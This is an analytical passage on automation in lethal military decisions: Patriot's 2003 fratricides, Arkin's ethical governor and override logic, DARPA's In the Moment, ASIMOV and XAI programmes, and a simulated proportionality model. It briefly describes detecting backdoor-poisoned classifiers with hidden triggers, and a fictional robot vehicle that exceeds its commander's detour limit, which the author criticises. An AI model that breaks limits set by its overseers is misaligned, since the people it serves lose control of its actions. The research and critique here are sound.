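The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements were confirmed successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. But two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

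These results are compatible with a very low error rate per aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, and about 60 Patriot fire units were in the region. The board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly aircraft sorties for every enemy missile. It also estimated that the units had millions of possible opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

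If each of the 60 units had one opportunity to misjudge each of the 41,000 flights, there were 2.46 million opportunities for error. If the chance of a wrongful shootdown was one in a million per opportunity, the expected number would be about 2.5, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−2.46), or about 91%. A 95% chance of having none during the war would require an error rate no higher than about one in 48 million.

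The real opportunities were less evenly spread and not independent. A battery in Kuwait could not detect every flight over Iraq, while an aircraft with a broken IFF set might pass several batteries on one trip. The calculation still shows why good performance in a few hundred test runs would have been poor evidence of safety. It also shows the same effect as the earlier example of false alarms among ordinary trucks, because nearly everything the radars detected was friendly.

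The board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot units, Navy ships and airborne radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which a few missiles flew among thousands of friendly aircraft.

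### What Hawley's team investigated

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help because he was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, led the project.

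The team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate. Vane wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the incidents were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. The team therefore wrote a broad account of the causes, beginning with design decisions made years before the war.

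Hawley had expected trouble as early as 1992, when he wrote a paper applying the research on automation to air defence and tried to persuade developers to be cautious with the automatic mode. He took up the subject in print in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994). A version of the 1992 paper eventually appeared in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A specialist from the Army's inquiry told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

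This makes his explanation more credible than one he had thought up afterwards, but it also means he began the investigation with a theory. The team studied two disasters and had no comparison group of crews who had seen a similar false track and held fire. Their evidence therefore supports a list of plausible causes, but not an estimate of how much each contributed.

### Why the crews believed the machine

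Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system the Army intended for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in it. According to Hawley, the Army then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training.

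As the software took over more of the work, the operators became supervisors. They had less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, and people find it very hard to stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens. Supervisors who have not been controlling the process are slower to notice a problem and to step in. They also lose skill through lack of practice, a problem Hawley compares to that of pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls.

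Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe the operator's role as a Catch-22. Designers automate a task because the machine can do it better than a person, then leave a person to overrule the machine when it is wrong. Patriot's developers assumed that operators could compensate for known classification errors, but never tested this.

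The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" used in training, which gave crews little practice in judgement. A crew could become fast and accurate at the drills without ever having to decide whether a track was real. The board also called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

The trust that worried Vane was partly official policy. Patriot's organisational culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training or procedures, so even a sceptical operator would have struggled to know when to doubt the system. Many operators probably also had some automation bias, as people do with other machines.

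### The remedies the Army adopted

Proposals for change fell into four groups.

| | Main proposals | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Correct the faults seen in 2003 and give operators more control | An upgrade called PDB-6, which the Army tested in 2006 |
| Identification equipment | Repair Mode 4, and warn aircrew of every IFF failure | The British were carrying out the Tornado recommendations by May 2004 |
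| Training | More expertise, with ambiguous cases and surprises | Cases like those of 2003 and lessons in querying the system, but little extra training time |
| Command procedure | A better shared air picture and more oversight of firing decisions | Additional oversight, and Air Force control over every Patriot shot |

The 2006 test is the most direct evidence on the software. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the dropped tracks and lost connections that lead to them. Besides the upgrade, the Army tried a new command post, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser, which was meant to take the firing decision away from the two people in the van.

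The poor results could have come from the software, the crews, or both, so they do not show that the upgrade was useless. The test crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required performance, and the problems discussed in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) were appearing again. The request to release the upgrade to the field still mostly ignored the human-performance problems.

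Better identification equipment would probably have saved the Tornado. It is less likely to have saved the F/A-18, because real ballistic missiles do not answer IFF queries, so getting no reply from a false missile track would have looked normal. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, which would help when an IFF set fails.

Procedures have a mixed record. The standby rule was meant to prevent a second shootdown, but it left the system one switch away from firing automatically. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched nothing more during the war. This is weak evidence that human oversight worked, because no more ballistic missiles came, and if one had, there might not have been time to get permission. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

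By then the Army had accepted that Patriot was not always right, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change. He also reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for. He gave no rates, so the errors may have become rarer, but his account offers little evidence that the remedies had solved the problem.

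### Better training or a better-designed job

Better training might well have prevented at least one of the shootdowns. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado really had a minute to decide, operators who knew how broad the criteria for classifying a track as a missile were might have waited for the track to change. A tactical director who had practised with launchers on standby in automatic mode might have remembered what switching them to "ready" would do. Hawley and Mares note that the Navy's research after the Vincennes shootdown led to a similar emphasis on expertise. In their summary, marginally skilled operators cannot build an adequate picture of the situation however good their equipment is.

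However, the Army had for years treated design problems as training problems. Hawley reviewed two decades of Patriot assessments and found that evaluators commonly dismissed difficulties with human performance as training issues for someone to fix later, and that most of these difficulties were never addressed. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

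Training also could not have given the Tornado crew the missing codes or communications equipment, and it cannot make people good at watching a screen for hours. Simulators help, but the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene are difficult to rehearse. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

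The F/A-18 case is the clearest argument for redesign. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement, so commanders who wanted a second check before firing had to improvise one by keeping the launchers on standby. A separate control that made launchers ready without authorising them to fire would have made the director's order unambiguous, and nobody would have had to remember which mode the batteries were in.

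This does not mean that a person should approve every shot. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. In the Tornado case, according to the British account, the crew did decide to launch, with little on the screen to give them reason to doubt the machine.

Better training alone would probably not have been enough to prevent the shootdowns, and a redesigned system would still need experts to run it. The Army could measure how much training and redesign each contribute by training crews to a higher standard, then testing them on both the old and new controls, with unannounced false tracks among many friendly aircraft.

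## Programmes to build legal and ethical limits into machines

The Patriot's software could start attacks, and the crew had to stop the wrong ones. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would stop a robot's unlawful attacks. The US Army Research Office funded the work from 2006. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes an artificial "conscience" whose limits come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. Arkin hoped that robots with such limits might act more humanely than people do under severe stress.

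### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin named the main component the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software chooses a lethal action, the governor either allows or blocks it.

It first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into short true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The robot's perception software must classify each object, for example as combatant or non-combatant, and give a certainty λ. The classification counts only if λ reaches a threshold τ that somebody set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better look.

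The governor then checks two kinds of constraint. Forbidding constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and describe attacks that the robot must never make. Obliging constraints come from the orders for the particular mission, and describe targets that the robot must attack. In symbols, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the rule for permission to fire is

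*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ).

*D* is true if the identification is certain enough. Each *F* is true if the attack would break a particular prohibition, and each *O* is true if a particular order requires the attack. A single true *F* blocks the attack. The robot also needs at least one true *O*, so it does not attack a lawful target without an order.

If an attack passes, the governor still has to find a weapon and a release position for it. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards any release position that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the others, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then looks up whether the target is important enough to justify that much harm.

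| Military necessity of the target | Highest level of collateral damage the prototype accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the harm is too great, the governor repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot holds fire.

### A simulated convoy beside a hospital

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one run, a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs found an enemy convoy inside its kill zone. A hospital stood to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The team had set the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposed an attack.

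*D* is true because the drone has identified the convoy with confidence. No *F* is true, and one *O* is true because the orders require attacks on enemy convoys, so the formula gives permission. The governor tries the bomb first because the team gave it a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for the Hellfire. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. Others would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of this importance. The governor eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, and the drone may release the bomb even though the people in the taxi could die.

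The prohibitions worked as intended here, but the choice of weapon is questionable. The governor stops searching at the first weapon that passes, in this case the bomb, so it finds the least harmful position for the bomb without checking whether the Hellfire missiles would do less harm. In the team's invented figures, the bomb can hurt civilians within 2,000 feet and a Hellfire within 20 feet. If each Hellfire has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A commander with a duty to spare civilians where feasible might well accept those odds to save the people in the taxi.

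In another run, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, a case modelled on a 2006 news report that American forces had declined to bomb a Taliban funeral. The relevant prohibition is *F* = *D* ∧ *L*, where *L* means that the target is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are true, so the governor blocks the attack. But the legal text stored with this constraint prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the formula prohibits attacks on anyone near it. Somebody had to choose this stricter version and decide how close counts as "near". A looser choice would have let the robot break the law while following its rules.

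### The responsibility advisor and the override

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a second component, the responsibility advisor, which makes a named person accept responsibility before an autonomous weapon leaves on a mission. The team designed it in response to critics who had argued that nobody could fairly take the blame for what such a weapon did.

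The operator logs in with his name, military ID number and the date of his last training. He picks a mission that a superior has already approved, then reads the obligations to use force one at a time, along with news stories about similar cases. The advisor then shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training. He types his name to accept final responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

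The advisor was also meant to explain refusals during the mission. If the governor blocked an attack, the operator would see each relevant prohibition with a plain-language reason, and could then read the underlying law. Because the governor applies explicit rules, this explanation would match its computation, as the evidence display in the Navy's TADMUS prototype did. The operator could not learn from it whether the statements used as inputs to the rules were true.

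The operator could then override the governor. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, would have to send separate coded messages to permit an attack that the governor had forbidden. The system would report the override to military lawyers and to international authorities. Arkin told Hyman he hoped this would discourage illegal engagements. One person could stop an attack at once, without reading anything. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits fire, so that the system can err only by holding fire.

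They define the final permission as the "exclusive or" of the governor's decision and the operator's override.

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire | No | Hold fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | May fire |
| May fire | No | May fire |
| May fire | Yes | Hold fire |

An override in this scheme reverses whatever the governor has decided, and the governor keeps re-evaluating as new data arrive. Suppose the operator overrides to stop an attack, and a second later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its permission. Taken literally, the formula now turns the operator's "stop" into permission to fire. The two-person check should catch this, but separate controls for stopping and permitting would avoid the problem. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 made a similar mistake, because the effect of his order depended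 on a mode he had lost track of.

### What the team built and what remained a design

The governor was a working prototype, but it ran only in simulation and used invented weapon data. The team had not yet chosen how to combine the drone's own identification with outside intelligence. It had also designed a way to build ethical limits into the robot's choice of actions from the start, but the demonstrations used a drone that tried to attack every identified enemy. Another component, which imitated guilt when battle damage was unexpectedly high, also ran in simulation.

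Arkin and colleagues call the responsibility advisor "partially implemented", and the working software they describe covers the steps before the mission. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for the funeral mission and for one based on a video in which an Apache helicopter pilot is ordered to kill a wounded man. The team was still running experiments on whether the advice would make users more likely to obey the law.

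Arkin told the Army that he had completed all the project's goals, which were to survey opinion and to design, implement and test the architecture. He was more modest in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, where he called the work "baby-steps" and said it was far from something an army could field. He told Hyman that he had received little or no feedback after handing the project in, and did not know whether the Defense Department would use it. In an interview with Weng, he said his group had since developed a version of the governor for health care.

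### The rules need to know who is a civilian

The main objection to the governor is that it relies on other software to identify targets, which is the hardest part. If the perception software labels a wedding party as enemy fighters with a certainty of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, *D* is true. The governor can then check every rule correctly and still permit an attack on civilians. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research, and argued that engineers would eventually achieve it.

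Missing information is also a problem. The governor presumably treats a statement as false if nothing in its data supports it. This makes the drone less likely to fire when it fails to detect an enemy, but more likely to fire when a hospital is missing from its map, because no prohibition then applies. A cautious human might wonder what a large unmarked building is, but the governor would need a constraint requiring it to consider the question.

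Proportionality is at least as hard. The governor can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, if it knows where they are, but a person has to decide how many deaths a given target is worth. The prototype stores that decision in its table of tolerances, whose values the team called purely hypothetical. The table allows even high collateral damage at the highest level of necessity. A better table could cap the harm, but someone would still have to rate the target's importance before the mission, and the rating could be out of date by the time the drone arrived.

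Arkin replies that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes murder them. He thinks robots could eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, though "not soon and not easily". A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure, and it doesn't get angry or seek revenge. He does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, and he lists identifying targets on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems. Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium while this research continues, and would limit such weapons to narrow missions such as countersniper operations, in wars between states where civilians are less likely to be present.

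Human performance is a reasonable standard, since rejecting a safer weapon because it is imperfect would lead to more deaths. Applying it requires testing soldiers and machines in the same situations and counting how often each attacks civilians and how often each lets real threats through. A general record of wartime atrocities is not enough, because it does not measure how often soldiers make mistakes in the particular missions Arkin has in mind.

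The governor would probably do more to prevent crimes than mistakes. A soldier who shoots a prisoner usually knows that the man is a prisoner, and a machine would have no anger to make it do the same. Arkin suggests that robots could avoid the "scenario fulfilment" that he links to the USS Vincennes, but the Patriot's software, which cannot feel fear or hysteria, still misclassified the British Tornado.

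Arkin reports that 66% of respondents to his online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s with a positive attitude to technology, so the figure doesn't represent public opinion. It does suggest that even people who view technology positively may not accept a robot that is only slightly better than a soldier.

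### Matching trusted experts and rating hard cases

A constraint has to encode a right answer, but competent people disagree about the right answer in many emergencies. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study machine decisions in such cases. DARPA chose medical triage as the test domain, where a medic with too many casualties must decide whom to treat first.

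Researchers give experts scenarios and work out which attributes, such as risk aversion or concern for fairness, influence their choices. They then adjust an algorithm to fit a particular profile of these attributes and measure how closely its choices match that profile. They also ask whether people would be willing to delegate decisions to it.

Suppose one medic treats the worst injured first, while another favours those most likely to survive. Over 20 scenarios, an algorithm tuned to the first medic might agree with her 18 times (90%) and with her colleague nine times (45%), but neither score would measure which choices saved more lives.

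Kitware, a software company working on the programme, published a test in 2024 with 62 written triage scenarios and six attributes. Its researchers shifted the choices of several language models towards a chosen attribute by describing it in the prompt. This is useful evidence that engineers can steer such models, but answering written questions is very different from treating patients.

The approach seems harder to justify for attacks, because an enemy may try hard to look like a civilian. A medic may not know how badly a patient is hurt, but seldom has to ask whether the patient is pretending to be someone else. A machine that matches a trusted expert's decisions also copies that person's errors. The captain of the USS Vincennes presumably had his superiors' trust before his ship shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. Willingness to delegate to a machine measures people's trust in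 it, which is valuable only if that trust is warranted.

Under another programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), DARPA is seeking benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA is not building weapons under this programme. In 2024 it selected contractors including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales, and planned to have them generate many increasingly difficult variations of a scenario.

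Arkin's convoy shows how a difficulty rating could work. The convoy is an easy case on an empty road. The taxi makes it harder, the hospital makes it harder still, and doubt about whether the trucks are military may matter more than either. A useful rating should agree with the judgement of experienced commanders and lawyers, and should predict where people and machines make more errors. It could then help an army keep a system out of situations beyond its ability. But if the system failed to notice the hospital, the rating would be misleadingly low.

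### Limits that a commander sets in advance

The quality of the constraints in Arkin's governor depends on how carefully people think them through. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders do more of this thinking before the mission and record the result in an "advance control directive". She is concerned with machines that act too fast for a person to follow, such as cyber defences, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention, such as submarine drones on long patrols.

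The model is the advance care directive, in which patients specify the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would similarly authorise a limited set of actions for a period in which nobody can intervene. To prepare, she would practise with the system in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. She would need to be free from coercion, fully informed and able to reason about probabilities and hypothetical situations. The directive should also cover failures to act, for example by specifying whether a drone on a secret patrol should help a stranded vessel.

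Devitt warns against letting decisions become a box-ticking ritual, which is a danger with Arkin's advisor. The operator must accept obligations one by one with a checkbox, and may stop reading them after doing this 50 times. Devitt's own proposal depends on long preparation, so it should be less vulnerable to this, provided armies allow time for that preparation in a war.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every combination of problems. She replies that engineers can restrict what a machine does, and that the machine will keep to the agreement. This does not seem to address the main reason care directives fail, which is that circumstances change. A machine that sticks rigidly to an outdated plan may be more dangerous than a doctor who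 departs from one. The proposal is more convincing for a defensive system in a small, well-understood area than for a long search over a populated area. Devitt offers a method and leaves the specific limits and risks for each weapon to later work.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They credit Devitt with the directives but base their own version on "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to do it. In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and the commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves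 the detour afterwards.

This was probably the right decision for the wounded soldier. But if the vehicle had been a weapon and the limit had concerned civilian deaths, approval afterwards would not have helped the people it killed. Devitt's directive would restrict the machine to its authorised actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues let it relax a limit to serve the commander's larger purpose. The stricter version seems safer for lethal force, at least when the alternative is to hold fire. The vehicle story is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence about how often a real machine would interpret its orders correctly.

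### A simulated proportionality assessment

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes an approach that keeps a human involved while the plan is still changing. It simulates an operator and an AI system that spend an hour judging whether a cyberattack on a coastal city's air-defence network would be proportionate. The attack would let aircraft through without a bombardment, but it could cut off hospital data links and maritime traffic control.

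The model represents the pair with six quantities: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust, the AI's authority and the human's mental workload. Each has an equation for how it changes. With the weights they chose, the AI's authority *U* changes at the rate

*dU*/*dt* = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*,

where *T* is trust, *S* is shared awareness and *σ* is uncertainty about the environment. At the start *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.35, so authority rises at a rate of 0.18.

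In the simulation, the pair learn from each other at first and the attack scores as slightly proportionate. Trust then collapses, the AI loses authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the model recommends delaying, replanning or abandoning the attack. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces the behaviour they would expect from military doctrine.

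That conclusion is too strong. Uncertainty is meant to limit the AI's authority, but its effect is weak. If *σ* runs from 0 to 1, authority would still rise at the start under the greatest possible uncertainty, because 0.2675 − 0.25 is positive. The workload equation also subtracts the share of work the human does by hand, so with positive weights, more manual work would make the operator less busy. The subtraction may be a misprint.

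A more basic problem with the score is that it makes the attack's military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so the advantage falls when the human takes back control. In law, the advantage comes from disabling the air defences and should not depend on who did the assessment. The negative score is therefore weak evidence of whether this attack would be lawful.

The simulation had no human participants. It represents the operator as a set of numbers that begins with an expertise of 0.50, so it cannot show how people would perform, including whether they would notice the hospital links, question a confident recommendation or give in to a superior who wanted the attack to go ahead. An experiment could give trained planners the same case with and without the AI's advice, include some errors in that advice, and compare their judgements with those of independent military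 lawyers.

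## DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from May 2017 to 2021 and tested its products on about 12,700 people. It dealt with systems that learn from data, unlike Arkin's governor, which followed written rules. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the problem that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are often the hardest to understand, while readable ones, such as decision trees, are often less accurate. They illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call notional, meaning that it shows an expected relationship rather than measured data.

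DARPA wanted users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. It defined an explainable system as one that gives the reasons for its outputs and conveys its strengths, its weaknesses and how it will behave in future, so the definition includes predictability.

### Two problem areas and eleven teams

The programme had two problem areas. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst searches large amounts of video and text with software that recommends items and often raises false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends an autonomous vehicle on missions, reviews what it did, and decides which tasks to give it next. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, these areas matched two kinds of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning, and two needs of the Defense Department. Neither area involved deciding whether to fire, although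 an analyst's report could contribute to that decision.

Eleven teams built explainable systems.

| Lead organisation | Area | Form of explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UC Berkeley | Both | Extra neural networks that learn to explain the first one |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Narratives from a causal model, built by experimenting on the system |
| UCLA | Both | A dialogue about what the system perceived, what caused what, and why it acted |
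| Oregon State | Autonomy | Pictures and text for people testing game-playing agents |
| PARC | Autonomy | Maps and tools for reviewing a simulated drone's missions |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Descriptions of an agent's behaviour and the training data behind it |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Answers to questions about images, with the visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Statements, highlighted image regions, similar cases and rejected alternatives |
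| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Readable probabilistic models of activities in video and text |
| Texas A&M | Data analytics | Simple models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | Training examples chosen to teach the user |

A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists its members as himself, Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, whose theory of expert recognition had shaped the Navy's TADMUS programme. In the team's model, an explanation changes the user's mental model, or her picture of how the system works. A better mental model may improve her performance and eventually lead her to trust the system in the right cases. Researchers can measure each step separately and so find, for example, that an explanation pleased users but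 taught them nothing.

The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Its plan compared four conditions: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and the best ordinary system, which could not provide explanations. The comparison with the ordinary system was necessary because making a model explainable might make it less accurate. Explanations could improve users' performance with the new system, but it would not be worth buying if they still did better with the ordinary one.

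The 2017 plan also included comparing the teams. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) scheduled a first phase in which developers proposed their own problems and a second in which they all worked on common ones. Two years later, Gunning and Aha made a looser commitment, writing that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems. Early test problems ranged from cooking videos to the strategy game StarCraft II, and results from such different tasks would not show which kind of explanation was best.

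### How three kinds of explanation work

In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs a truck and its classifier gives the image a score of 0.90 for "launcher". A saliency map highlights the parts of the image that most influenced that score. One simple way to make the map is to cover one part of the image at a time, run the classifier again, and record how much the score falls.

| Part covered | New score | Fall in score |
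| --- | --- | --- |
| Long tube on the back | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Dirt track under the wheels | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cab | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The map would be brightest over the tube and almost as bright over the dirt track. The brightness over the track is a warning sign, because the classifier should also recognise a launcher on a paved road. Perhaps most of the launchers in the training images stood on dirt. But the map shows only which parts of the image influenced the classifier, not whether it responds to the tube as a launch tube or as any long dark shape. The operator may assume the former because she would look for a launch tube herself.

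An explanation by example would instead show the operator images from the training data. In Gunning's illustration, a classifier labels a face angry because it resembles one set of faces and differs from another. The Rutgers team used a method called Bayesian teaching, which selects the examples most likely to lead a learner to the model's conclusion. If the explanation for the drone classifier's label were six pictures of launchers on dirt tracks, an attentive operator might notice the problem there too.

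The third kind explains an agent, a program that chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to predict how much reward each action will bring, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Engineers can split that prediction by type of reward. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent expects from action *a* in situation *s*, then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*),

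where each term covers one type, and the user sees the terms as bars. Suppose the drone can fly closer to the truck or stay where it is. For flying closer it expects 6 points for information, −3 for the risk of being shot down and −1 for fuel, a total of 2. For staying it expects 2, −0.5 and −0.5, a total of 1, so it flies closer. An operator who knows of an anti-aircraft gun nearby can see that −3 is far too optimistic.

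These bars show the quantities the agent actually compared, which makes them more dependable than an explanation made up afterwards. But they don't show why the agent expected −3. A neural network produced that number, and the operator would need another explanation for it.

### What the user studies found

Turek summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021. He had led the programme with Gunning, and wrote its published retrospective with Gunning, Vorm and Wang. Of the 12,700 participants, 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for example on a website that pays people for small tasks, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

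People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions without explanations. This preference matters little for a weapon, because people can like an explanation that misleads them. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially useful in unusual cases.

This last finding is the most encouraging one for lethal-force decisions, because wrong outputs can get the wrong people killed. But the user does not know in advance which outputs are wrong, so she has to study the explanations of the right ones too. Turek also reports that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make performance worse. In the earlier example of 198 launcher alarms, half a minute of extra reading per alarm would add 99 minutes. A Patriot crew that had a minute or less to decide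 could not have used most of what the programme built.

UC Berkeley's team let people give a self-driving system written rules as advice, which raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Turek reports that the advice also made the driving safer. Without that improvement, the extra trust would be a questionable benefit. He adds that the measures could change over time, so a good result from one session may not last through months of use.

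A study by the Rutgers team and GE Healthcare was loosely connected to military use because it applied explanation by example to pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is a common battlefield injury. Radiologists predicted the algorithm's diagnoses better than they identified the condition themselves. This is good evidence that they understood the algorithm, but a doctor who can predict a wrong diagnosis still needs to know that it is wrong. Only a comparison with radiologists who saw no examples would show how much the examples helped.

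The tools also helped engineers. Berkeley's "guided zoom" checks whether a classifier relies on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training, and corrects some of its mistakes. On a set of aircraft images it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers used an explanation tool to find "poisoned" classifiers, in which someone has tampered with the training so that a hidden trigger, such as a patch of colour, causes a wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. An enemy has a motive to poison a targeting classifier, and an engineer checking for this before delivery has hours to do so.

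*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's account of its own work in the programme, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. It concludes that developers have to tailor explanations closely to the situation.

### A game in which no explanation won

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, is an unusually candid account of the Oregon State team's studies. The team wanted explanations that would let people decide when an agent should act on their behalf. The participants were not AI experts.

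For the first study, the team built a simple game in which an agent controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants and repeatedly chose which one to attack. The researchers assigned 124 people to four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both maps and bars. In a two-hour session, each person predicted 14 of the agent's decisions, seeing the actual decision and any explanation after each prediction. Participants then wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, which the researchers scored.

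Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than saliency maps did, but success in every group varied greatly from one decision to the next. No group showed evidence of improving with practice. Explanations could therefore help people describe how the agent worked without making them reliable at predicting its moves, and prediction is the skill an operator about to release a weapon would need more.

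No explanation was clearly best, but the study was too small to show that they were equally good or to rule out modest benefits. If the groups were equal in size, each had 31 people. With about half of each group predicting a given move correctly, two groups would have had to differ by roughly 25 percentage points on that move for the difference to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a coherent model of its game. It was "model-free", meaning it had learned which actions worked without learning to predict what would happen next. They built a "model-based" agent for a new game based on StarCraft II, in which two players buy military units every 30 seconds. This agent predicted how the game would continue after each possible purchase, estimated the value of the resulting positions, and chose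 accordingly. The full branching tree of predictions explained the choice completely and accurately, but it was far too big to read, so users saw a selection of its branches.

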